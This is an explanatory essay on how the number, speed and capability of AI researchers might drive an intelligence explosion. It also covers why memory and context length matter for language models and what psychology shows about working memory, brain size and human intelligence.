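Whether AI research still leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. The table illustrates Trammell's three cases with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5. Each time algorithm quality doubles, the number of available researchers also doubles, but the number who can usefully work at once may grow by less.

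| Growth in the useful number of researchers, per doubling of algorithm quality | Change in the growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +15% | The explosion that the usual model predicts |
| 80% | +7% | A slower explosion |
| 64% | None | Steady exponential growth, perhaps faster than before |

If the useful number grew by less than 64%, progress in this example would slow down.

Trammell also argues that AI researchers may coordinate better than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and view of a project, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. He therefore thinks switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. AI researchers presumably also won't leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that this would help technology advance.

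AIs may also come to think more differently from one another than people do, because developers can alter a neural network much more freely than a brain. At present they think much more alike than people do, which Trammell considers a severe limitation. He suggests that 100 Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies that start out identical are easy to brief but likely to have the same ideas, so there is some tension between easy briefing and diverse thinking.

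The ceiling could rise quickly if AI learns to organise its own work. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he was wrong to expect that people would have to design organisations for agents, much as they build companies. He now considers organising work one more thing that AI can learn. The self-organised programming teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested did badly, but they used older models.

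Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. This would measure the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

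### A company with one week

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland estimate how much an AI company would gain from more researchers and more time by asking how much it would lose with fewer researchers and less time. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
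| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of today's leading companies | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

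AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, doing 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. Because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, they infer that it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is about twentyfold.

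They allow for crowding by giving AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, and SlowCorp a fifth as many. The two changes have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 for the smaller workforces and 0.3 for the larger ones, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. On these assumptions, adding the extra researchers helps about as much as making the original ones three times as fast. The AI researchers are 50 times as fast, so most of AutomatedCorp's advantage in labour comes from speed rather than numbers.

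Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do very badly but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better than NormalCorp has to explain why extra labour would stop helping much at just the level companies have now. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens 50 times slower than people considering the same question. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that working at human speed would hardly help them.

A commenter on the post objects that part of SlowCorp's loss comes from suddenly having to work with an unfamiliar ratio of people to chips. It has 625,000 chips per employee, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and nobody has developed methods for using so many. It also could not complete an ordinary large training run, which takes more than a week. AutomatedCorp would not gain from the opposite change in this ratio, and might also lose from it at first.

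The commenter thinks a fair comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world where labour had always been scarce and compute plentiful. Companies there would have automated more of their testing and found ways to train models in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter can't guess by how much and so has no estimate for AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland anticipated part of this objection with a comparison to growing wheat, where 100 times less water ruins the harvest but 100 times more hardly improves it. They doubt that this asymmetry matters much in AI, because the compute used for research grew more than ten-millionfold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, and remained useful. The commenter replies that researchers had time to adapt as compute grew. That reply undermines the estimate of ten, which relied on imagining SlowCorp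 in today's world, but it does not show that faster researchers would achieve little.

Greenblatt and Lifland also tell readers to ignore any difference in how long experiments can run. In practice, an experiment that takes a day would seem like 50 days to a researcher working 50 times as fast. Such researchers could plan more carefully while they waited, but if each experiment depended on the result of the last, their speed would save little time.

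### Faster answers or harder problems

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding agents mainly increases speed. A team can solve many problems sooner than one agent, but as it grows, its ability to solve harder problems improves less and less, and may stop improving. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

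His evidence comes from experiments on how well groups of agents solve harder problems. One chart compares the results with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion, at the scale of 100 agents. Another extends the curves to a billion agents, where the experimental curves end up orders of magnitude below the assumed ones. He scales each curve by its own gain from one agent to ten.

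The gap depends on the shape of the curves. If one unit is the performance gained by going from one agent to ten, and performance grows as the number of agents to the power 0.7, a billion agents gain about 500,000 units. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, they gain nine. At 100 agents the gains would be six units and two, so experiments of that size can distinguish the two shapes, but they can't show that either continues to a billion agents, 10 million times as many. Naam acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result.

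The experiments measure the share of a fixed set of problems that a team solves. That share can't exceed 100%, so a curve of these scores has to flatten. The growth equation describes the rate of progress, which has no such maximum.

The philosopher Toby Ord got a more favourable result by comparing teams of agents with a single agent that uses more tokens. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), he found that multiplying the number of agents by ten achieves as much as giving a single agent three to five times the tokens. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, similar to human teams. In one comparison, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to match its performance. Each of the four therefore wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence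 explosion less likely.

Ord and Naam could both be right. Ten agents may perform as well as one agent with four times the tokens, but four times the tokens may let an agent solve only slightly harder problems. If AI improves through many small discoveries that a single agent can already make, a team that makes them sooner will speed up progress. Naam's argument is stronger if progress depends on ideas that no current agent would find.

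Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This suggests very low returns to AI labour, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. AI agents may have helped researchers choose better experiments, or OpenAI may have lacked the compute to run many more.

### Better researchers

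Noah Smith, an economist who published Naam's argument on his blog, is unsure how much the limits on teams matter while the models keep improving. Naam's doubts are about copies of today's models. If each agent becomes better at research, a team of the same size can achieve more without extra coordination.

*TasteVal* (2026) examines one part of this, research taste, which is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Better taste yields more progress from the same experimental compute. The study estimates that the value of AI systems' taste doubles with every 4.6 points they gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might develop once it automates coding, had assumed a doubling about every eight points. With the new figure, improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The study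 calls these results naive extrapolations, and they also assume that the parts of research taste it did not measure improve as well.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead concludes that more capable AI researchers are not enough to sustain exponential growth. In its model, greater capability raises the limit on what they could achieve, but they approach that limit only if their number also grows. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more researchers. Without it, their number stays fixed, and ideas eventually become too hard to find for exponential growth to continue. A company in this model needs AI researchers that are more capable and also need less compute, so it still has to find useful work for a growing number of them.

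## Memory as a resource for machines

*Why AI changes the economics of computer memory* (2025), an essay that offers no measurements, argues that memory is becoming a resource that keeps adding capability, much as compute does. An ordinary program needs enough fast memory for the data it is working on and gains little from more. On this view, a thinking system can always use more memory to keep more evidence and lines of reasoning active, though each extra gigabyte helps a little less than the last.

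In the claim that extra memory scales general intelligence, "memory" can mean three quantities: how much a machine stores, how fast it can reach what it stores, and how much it can use together in one step. A hard disk may hold a whole library but be slow to return a page, and the program that reads the page may compare only two words at a time. Adding more disks lets the machine store more, but doesn't make it return a page faster or compare more words at once.

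A language model stores knowledge in its parameters and any outside files, and the chip's memory determines how quickly the model can read it. The context window limits how much text the model can use at once, but it may be able to combine far less than that in one pass, as Lee's room puzzle showed.

### What a fixed memory rules out

Suppose a machine with 10 bits of memory reads a text from left to right and must decide whether it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Ten bits allow 1,024 states, but a text can start with anywhere from 0 to 1,024 opening brackets, which makes 1,025 possible counts. At least two of these counts, say 300 and 700, must therefore leave the machine in the same state. If 300 closing brackets follow, the machine gives the same answer in both cases, and one answer is wrong. More time doesn't help, and rereading the text only means that the machine fails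 on longer texts instead. Unlimited memory removes the limit, though even 40 bits are enough to count to a trillion.

Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, proves that a system can run any program if it keeps its current state from one step to the next and can reliably look up its earlier states. For example, a unit that can only test whether a number is above zero can count once it can store a running total. He concludes that advances in computing come from better memory rather than from more complex basic operations. But the theorem assumes unlimited storage and time, so it also applies to a 1980s home computer with an endless supply of disks.

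A transformer that writes out its steps also meets this standard if its context window is long enough. The required length is proportional to the memory the program uses.

### Stored answers in place of computation

Children memorise the 100 products of single digits and use them to work out longer products. Memorising the longer products is impractical because a table for all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, while the school method needs 100 single-digit multiplications and some additions for each pair. As with Rule 110, a complete table grows exponentially, in this case with the number of digits. Building the table also requires computing every entry first, so it saves work only if people look up the same entries repeatedly.

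Storing a few intermediate results can save far more computation than storing final answers. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that computes the 50th number from this definition without storing earlier results performs about 12.6 billion additions, because it recalculates the same small cases repeatedly. Keeping the last two numbers at each step reduces this to 48 additions.

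### How little memory a long computation needs

In 2025 the computer scientist Ryan Williams proved that any computation of a certain kind can manage with much less memory than theorists had thought possible. The result, in Williams (2025), *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, applies to multitape Turing machines, idealised computers that keep their data on several long tapes and move at most one cell along each tape per step. In t steps, such a machine can write on at most about t cells per tape. A proof from 1975 showed that a rearranged computation needs only about t/log t cells. Williams reduced this to about

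√(t log t)

For a computation of a trillion steps, the memory requirement falls from 25 billion cells to about 6 million, ignoring constant factors. Few had expected this. In 1986 Michael Sipser derived a result about random algorithms by assuming that such savings are impossible, according to Computational Complexity's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025).

The proof divides the t-step run into blocks of b steps. A tape head can't move more than b cells in b steps, so each block reads and changes only a few stretches of tape, and its result depends on only a few earlier blocks. Those blocks depend on earlier ones, which gives a tree with the final block at the top and about t/b levels. Evaluating the tree in the obvious way means storing a result of about b bits at every level, which takes about b × t/b = t bits and so saves no memory.

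James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to reuse the same b bits at every level, even while they still hold data that the program needs. Suppose two registers contain numbers a and b, and the program has to add the product xy to a third register, where x and y are results from lower in the tree. It adds x to the first register and y to the second, later subtracts both again, and along the way adds or subtracts the product of the two registers four times:

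(a + x)(b + y) − (a + x)b − a(b + y) + ab = xy

At the end, a and b are back in place, and x and y have taken up no extra space. With this kind of reuse, evaluating the whole tree takes about b + (t/b) log b memory, where b is again the length of a block. The two terms are about equal when b is √(t log t), which gives Williams's bound.

Saving memory this way makes the program take much longer to run. In the small example, it has to compute x and y twice each, once to add them and once to subtract them. Each node triggers four computations below it instead of two, so over 20 levels the total rises from about a million to about a trillion. The real algorithm combines long strings of bits and recomputes far more. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) puts the running time of Williams's method at 2 to a power proportional to √(t log t), where t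 is the original number of steps. For a trillion original steps, that is a number with about two million digits. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) considers practical uses unlikely.

Ordinary computers can jump to any address in memory, so a block of steps may depend on many earlier blocks, and Williams's proof doesn't cover these computers in general. Henzinger and colleagues report that OpenAI has since found a better method for machines with a single tape. This method implies that t steps on a random-access computer need only about t^(4/5) units of memory, or roughly 4 billion for a trillion steps. Williams announced further extensions of his own in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (2026).

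The theorem also shows that some problems a machine can solve with memory s require nearly s² steps, so in this respect memory is the stronger resource. Williams explained the difference to Quanta Magazine: "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time." For someone deciding whether to buy memory, the exponential slowdown matters more, because a machine with too little memory may be able to solve a problem in principle but take impractically long to do it.

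### What the context window holds

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the context window has to hold everything specific to the task: the instructions, documents, search results and the model's own reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a million-token window. Filling it once costs $8 at the prices in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

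Attention gives every token in the window a relevance score, and a token with score s gets a weight of

eˢ / (sum of e^score over all tokens)

Suppose the token with the answer scores 12 points higher than each neutral token around it. Its weight is then e¹², or about 163,000, times that of each neutral token, so it gets 84% of the total weight among 32,000 neutral tokens. One rival token with the same score as the answer cuts that to 46%, and five rivals cut it to 16%. With no rivals but a million neutral tokens, the answer gets only 14%, and it would have to score about 3.4 points higher to keep its 84%.

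Each attention head compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per head. A text ten times as long requires about 100 times as many comparisons. To write each new token, the chip also has to fetch a stored record of every earlier one. Longer text therefore takes more compute and memory traffic, even when most of it is irrelevant.

### Whether models use a long context well

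A language model's accuracy usually falls as its context grows, which researchers call *context rot*. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) tested whether the extra length or the extra content causes the drop. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, keeping the text's length and the statement's position fixed and varying only the surrounding text.

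A 1.5-billion-parameter model was right at least 96% of the time in texts of up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to 11–21% when the filler was statements about 51 different nouns in the same form as the original statement. Nearly all of this drop came from statements that gave the river a second code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97–100% of the time without such a conflict and 25–52% of the time with at least one. The share of attention on the original statement explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' errors, while text length explained 2–8%.

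Liu interprets the drop as competition for attention, but the test understates the models' ability. If a text gives two codes for the river in the same wording, even a perfect reader has to guess which one the tester wants. A fairer test gives a series of values for the same item and requires the latest one, so there is one right answer. Liu cites one such study, in which accuracy fell towards zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. Outdated information can therefore reduce a model's accuracy even when the text makes clear which value is current. Psychologists call a similar effect in people proactive interference.

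The length of the input may still impair a model's reasoning by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that placed essay text between the evidence and the question. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters sometimes failed the long version of a problem they could solve in its short version, even after correctly retrieving all the evidence. In another condition, the researchers prevented the models from attending to the filler but left the evidence as far from the question as before. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens.

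Liu reproduced this drop on the knowledge test MMLU, but doubts that it measures the effect of length. Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the positions, which never occurs in training. In the code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. On MMLU with about 4,000 added tokens, that model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with hidden text and 36.0% with blank space. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU at greater lengths, so the effect of length on reasoning remains unsettled. All these models are also small by 2026 standards.

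Joining many distant facts is harder than finding one. The current models that fell to chance on the harder state-tracking problems did so even though the problems fit well within their context windows. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents. Their accuracy dropped sharply as episodes grew longer, but length alone did not explain the failures. Agents struggled when they had to keep updating a record over many steps, and they did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool output, even at the same total length.

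### The n-back test

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT showed a limit much like that of human working memory. The experiment used the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant responds whenever the current letter matches the one n steps earlier. People's performance typically drops sharply at n = 3. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 sequences of 24 letters for each n from 1 to 3, with eight matches in each sequence.

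They measured performance by d′, which compares the rate of correct responses with the rate of false alarms. A participant who responds to 69% of matches and 31% of non-matches has a d′ of about 1. The researchers defined the capacity limit as the n at which d′ falls to about 1. The model's limit was about 3. It stayed there when the model received feedback or explained its answers, but fell when irrelevant symbols surrounded the letters.

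The model's performance resembles people's less than it appears to. A person has to remember the recent letters and discard old ones, while the model had the whole sequence in its context window and could not have forgotten any of it. Its errors must have come from picking the wrong letter or misapplying the rule. A version of the task with a mark moving around a grid supports this explanation. The model did better on larger grids, perhaps because positions repeated less often and so were less confusing. Gong and colleagues also stopped at n = 3, so they could not see whether performance levelled off or kept falling.

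Later models can keep track of much more, at least when they can write as they go. The best models in Lee's experiment, which allowed this, followed 1,000 room swaps. The task differs from n-back, but the result shows that a limit of three items is not a general property of language models.

### Notes, caches and retrieval

An agent may produce more text in one task than it can use well. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of real software tasks. Much of such an agent's token use can come from rereading its history. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens per turn for 150 turns, its history is only 150,000 tokens long, but rereading it at every turn adds up to 11.3 million tokens.

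A cache avoids most of that cost by keeping the model's processed records between turns. Claude Fable 5.2 has a 98% discount on cached input, so the reading in this example costs about $3 instead of $91. The model still receives the same text and has the same chance of solving the problem, so the extra memory here only avoids repeated processing.

Notes let an agent continue a task that would otherwise outgrow its context window or fill it with outdated material. Their usefulness depends on what they keep. Some agents summarise only when the window is nearly full, by which time old errors have been affecting their work for many steps. Others summarise at regular intervals and may discard details that the current subtask still needs. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents in environments of increasing size. Performance generally fell as the environments grew, but better methods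 of managing the context substantially raised the agents' success rate.

The clearest gains come from records of intermediate results that later steps depend on. GPT-6 Astra had its preserved reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, a small program kept track of the rooms for the weaker models in Lee's experiment, and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had the shared graph. In the first two cases, the same models finished problems they had often failed without these records.

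Retrieval, which searches an outside store and copies the results into the model's context window, helps most when the model lacks a particular fact. It tends to return the passages most similar to the question, which may include outdated answers. Liu therefore recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before shortening the context. *AgentLongBench* reports that existing retrieval and memory systems do not reliably help agents track a changing situation over many steps. A store of past text doesn't show which facts still hold unless something updates it.

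*Why AI changes the economics of computer memory* describes a hypothetical AI scientist that holds a whole field in view and notices that an experiment from 2007 contradicts a result published yesterday. Suppose the field has 10,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. A window of a million tokens holds 100 papers, so a model needs at least 10,100 windows to see every pair of papers together. With a window ten times as long, it needs at least 100. Each longer window takes 100 times as many attention comparisons, so the total number of comparisons is about the same, though the model reads only a tenth as many tokens. The longer window therefore makes finding contradictions between two papers more efficient, but a model with the shorter window could find them too.

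The larger window helps more when a discovery depends on more papers at once. Covering every group of three papers takes at least a million of the smaller windows but only about 1,000 of the larger ones. Searching notes on each paper's main results would take much less compute with either window, but the notes might leave out the detail that reveals the contradiction.

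## Whether people with more working memory or larger brains are more intelligent

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and those who can keep more in mind tend to reason better. People with larger brains also score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. These correlations suggest that more working memory or a larger brain makes a person more intelligent, but they come from comparing different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person's working memory or brain grew.

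### How psychologists measure working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can repeat back seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when an experiment prevents people from rehearsing or grouping the items.

Grouping, or *chunking*, means treating several items as one familiar unit. Most people cannot repeat the digits 106617891969 from memory, but someone who recognises the years 1066, 1789 and 1969 has only three things to remember. Cowan's limit applies to chunks, so the number of digits or words a person can hold depends on what they already know.

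In a change-detection task, participants see several coloured squares for a moment. After a blank screen, one square reappears, sometimes in a new colour, and they say whether it changed. Someone who remembers K of the N squares knows the answer with probability K/N and otherwise has to guess. Guessing adds equally to correct reports of a change and to false alarms, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one rate from the other:

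K = N × (rate of correct reports − rate of false alarms)

If a participant shown eight squares reports 65% of the changes, and also reports a change in 15% of trials without one, their capacity is four squares.

Complex span tasks add a second job to remembering a list. In operation span, people alternate between checking an equation, such as 4 + 3 = 7, and seeing a letter, then repeat the letters in order. The n-back task, which Gong and colleagues gave to ChatGPT, requires people to keep replacing old items with new ones. Working on remembered items seems to matter more than just storing them. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reports that repeating digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating them forwards.

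### The correlation with fluid intelligence

A correlation of 0 means two measures are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

In *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!* (1990), Kyllonen and Christal reported that working memory and reasoning correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 in four samples of US Air Force recruits, about 2,100 people in all. Engle and colleagues (1999) found a correlation of only 0.59 among 133 students.

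In 2005, three groups estimated the correlation between working memory and intelligence. Ackerman and colleagues averaged the results of 86 samples and got 0.48. Kane and colleagues used 14 data sets, with more than 3,100 young adults, and got 0.72. Oberauer and colleagues re-analysed Ackerman's data and got 0.85. Working memory therefore accounts for 23%, 52% or 72% of the variation in intelligence, depending on the analysis.

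Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers compare single tests and others compare *latent factors*, which are estimates of what several tests of the same ability have in common. A single test also measures other things, such as skill at arithmetic or luck on the day. Suppose the factors for working memory and fluid intelligence correlate at 0.72, a span task correlates at 0.7 with the working memory factor, and a reasoning test correlates at 0.75 with the fluid intelligence factor. If the two tests have nothing else in common, they correlate at only 0.72 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.38. *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities* (Little, Lewandowsky and Craig, 2014) reports this effect in 126 people. Operation span alone correlated at 0.36 with a reasoning test, while the average of four memory tasks correlated at 0.56.

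Latent factors can also overstate the relationship. Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic problems to measure both working memory and reasoning, so people who were good at arithmetic did well on both. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) describes a study in which a correlation of 0.94 fell to 0.74 after the researchers controlled for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. In another study, working memory accounted for all the variation in reasoning scores under a strict time limit, but only 36% when people had almost unlimited time. Hurried test-takers rarely reach the hardest items, so their scores reflect less of the slow checking and reconsidering that difficult problems need.

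### Whether capacity matters more on harder problems

In 1990 Carpenter, Just and Shell proposed how a small working memory could limit reasoning. They studied Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Each item is a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker chooses it from eight options. The figures follow rules, such as one more dot in each column. Harder items tend to combine more rules, and the test-taker has to remember the rules already found while looking for the next. The number of rules in an item, counting repeated uses, accounted for 57% of the variation between items in how often people solved them.

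Four studies found that working memory scores did not correlate more strongly with performance on harder reasoning items. If capacity limits people in this way, one might expect a stronger correlation on those items, because nearly everyone can remember one rule. In Wiley and colleagues (2011), the correlation with operation span was 0.25 for items with one rule, 0.24 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.21 for four. The other studies were Salthouse (1993), Unsworth and Engle (2005) and Burgoyne and colleagues (2019). Several of these researchers concluded that something other than capacity, probably control over attention, links working memory to reasoning.

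Little and colleagues thought one memory task was too crude to reveal the pattern. With four tasks, the correlation did rise as the items got harder.

| Study and measure | Correlation with the whole test | Change on harder items |
|---|---|---|
| Wiley and colleagues, one memory task | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Little and colleagues, one memory task | 0.36 | No significant rise |
| Little and colleagues, four memory tasks | 0.56 | Significant rise |

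Neither result can settle the question. In *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations*, Smolen and Chuderski (2015) point out that when nearly everyone solves an item, or nearly everyone fails it, scores on that item vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The correlation should therefore be highest for items of medium difficulty, whatever causes intelligence.

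Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test*, reached the same conclusion by simulating people whose capacity really did affect their reasoning. In their simplest model, the chance of solving an item is

1/8 + (7/8) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the person's ability, which is their capacity plus everything else that helps, and d is the number of rules the item requires. The 1/8 is the chance of guessing correctly, and a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between c and d.

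Suppose a is 2 and two people have abilities of 3 and 4. They solve an item with a demand of 1 98% and nearly 100% of the time. At a demand of 3.5, they succeed 36% and 76% of the time. At a demand of 6, they succeed 13% and 14% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Ability affects the chance of success at every level of demand, but the difference is visible only when the demand is close to their abilities.

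Frischkorn and Oberauer ran 12,000 simulations of each of three versions of the capacity hypothesis. As the items got harder, the correlation could rise, fall or stay level, depending largely on the average capacity of the sample. Little's and Wiley's results are therefore both compatible with the hypothesis. The same problem affects any attempt to test attention control or mental speed by comparing easy and hard items.

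### Taking working memory away

Hagemann and colleagues tested whether working memory affects reasoning scores by reducing how much of it people had available. They randomly assigned 60 students to four groups, and all of them worked on 18 items from Raven's advanced test while listening to a metronome that ticked once a second. One group said a random digit aloud on every tick, which requires constant attention. The second group counted from one to four repeatedly, the third pressed four keys in order, and the fourth did nothing extra. Only saying random digits lowered scores, and it accounted for 15% of the variation in them.

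In a second experiment, 60 other students did three working-memory tasks under the same conditions. This time the conditions accounted for about 40% of the variation. Hagemann and colleagues argue that if reasoning were little more than working memory, the interference should have affected both kinds of test about equally.

But the gap is smaller than those figures suggest, because the 40% includes the effects of counting and key-pressing, which impaired two of the memory tasks but not reasoning. The random digits alone accounted for 17–30% of the variation on the memory tasks when compared with the other conditions. The 15% also depends on how much capacity the random digits used up, so it doesn't measure how much of the natural difference between people comes from working memory. The experiment is good evidence that working memory affects reasoning, but weaker evidence of how much.

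The effect may also depend on how hard the problem is. In Rao and Baddeley (2013), people who counted backwards while solving easier matrices took longer than the other groups but did not make significantly more errors. Hagemann's students, who had harder matrices, made more errors but took no longer. Hagemann and colleagues suggest that people can make up for lost capacity on an easy problem by working more slowly, but that on a hard one they forget part of the problem before they can use it. If so, people with less memory would solve easy problems more slowly and be unable to solve some hard ones.

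### What working memory and reasoning have in common

Psychologists disagree about which part of working memory matters for reasoning. Some emphasize attention control, and think people with high working memory spans reason well because they keep their goal in mind and ignore distractions. For example, people with high spans are better than people with low spans at looking away from a sudden flash and at following one voice while ignoring another.

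Smolen and Chuderski cite studies that favour storage over attention control. In these studies, simple memory tasks predicted fluid intelligence at least as well as attention-control tasks did, provided that people could not rehearse or chunk the items. Chuderski adds that the evidence for attention control comes mainly from the flash task, with little from other established measures. *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* (Cochrane, Simmering and Green, 2019) reports results from 42 children and 80 adults who were given 13 tasks. Two attention tasks, tracking moving objects and judging how many objects there were, predicted reasoning scores, but they added nothing once the researchers accounted for memory scores.

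Chuderski thinks fluid intelligence is the ability to represent relations, which means keeping track of the role each object plays, such as which of two shapes is to the left of the other. Discovering rules seems to matter less. In two of three experiments, Raven's test correlated more strongly with working memory when people were taught its rules beforehand and didn't have to discover them. If relations limit reasoning, storing more objects might not be enough, because going from four objects to eight raises the number of pairs from six to 28.

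In Kovacs and Conway's *process overlap theory*, each test draws on many mental processes rather than a single underlying capacity, and most tests share the processes that direct attention and control other processes. Hagemann and colleagues think their results fit this theory because the random-digit task, which occupied those shared processes, lowered reasoning scores, while tasks that occupied only verbal or spatial memory did not. If either this theory or the attention-control account is right, extra storage alone would do little to improve reasoning, much as Sotala argued about adding memory chips to a simulated brain.

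### Training working memory

If capacity limits reasoning, training that increases capacity should also raise fluid intelligence. Jaeggi and colleagues reported such an effect in 2008. Their participants practised a dual n-back task, which requires following two streams of items at once, for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. The task got harder as they improved. Afterwards they did better on matrix tests than people who had not trained. Training accounted for 7% of the variation in scores, and people who trained for longer gained more.

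However, the control groups had done nothing in the meantime, so the trained participants may have done better because they expected to improve or tried harder. Their scores on reading span, another measure of working memory, did not improve.

Two later studies also gave control groups something to practise. Chooi and Thompson (2012) used an n-back task that never got harder, and Redick and colleagues (2013) used a visual search task. In both studies, people who trained on the adaptive n-back task got much better at it. In Chooi and Thompson's study, they improved by 44% after 20 days. But they did not improve significantly more than the control groups on other tests of working memory or on fluid intelligence. In Redick's study, the n-back trainees' average scores fell on six of the eight reasoning tests.

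Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 87 studies of working-memory training. Training raised scores on the trained task or very similar ones by about 0.8 standard deviations (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale), relative to control groups that practised something else. By the same comparison, scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations on other working-memory tasks and by an average of less than 0.1 in reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. Programmes that train many different tasks have had mixed results. Watrin and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that even two years of training raised intelligence.

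These failures are weaker evidence against the capacity hypothesis than they seem, because the training may have barely changed capacity. If capacity rose by 0.3 standard deviations and its effect on reasoning were as strong as their correlation of 0.72, reasoning should have risen by about 0.2 standard deviations. The observed gain was smaller, so either the effect of capacity is weaker than the correlation, or people mostly learned strategies that also worked on other memory tasks.

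### A man who could repeat 79 digits

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an extreme case of learning a strategy. S.F., a student with an ordinary memory, practised repeating random digits for about an hour a day, three to five days a week. After more than 230 hours of practice over a year and a half, his span had risen from seven digits to about 79.

S.F. was a keen runner and had learned to treat groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the digits did not make a plausible time, he often used ages or dates instead. He then combined these groups into larger ones.

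S.F.'s digit span had increased elevenfold, but when the researchers gave him letters instead, his span fell back to about six. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory and retrieve them in order, but he probably couldn't hold more chunks in working memory than before. Chunking can make people far better at a task they know well, but it doesn't give them the knowledge they need for a new one.

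### Brain size

The first researchers to compare brain size on scans with IQ scores, in the early 1990s, found a correlation of 0.51. Most later studies found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies, with more than 26,000 people in total, and found an average correlation of 0.24. Repeating the analysis with many different choices of data and method gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Selective reporting had probably inflated the average somewhat, but correlations were higher for tests that measure general intelligence better.

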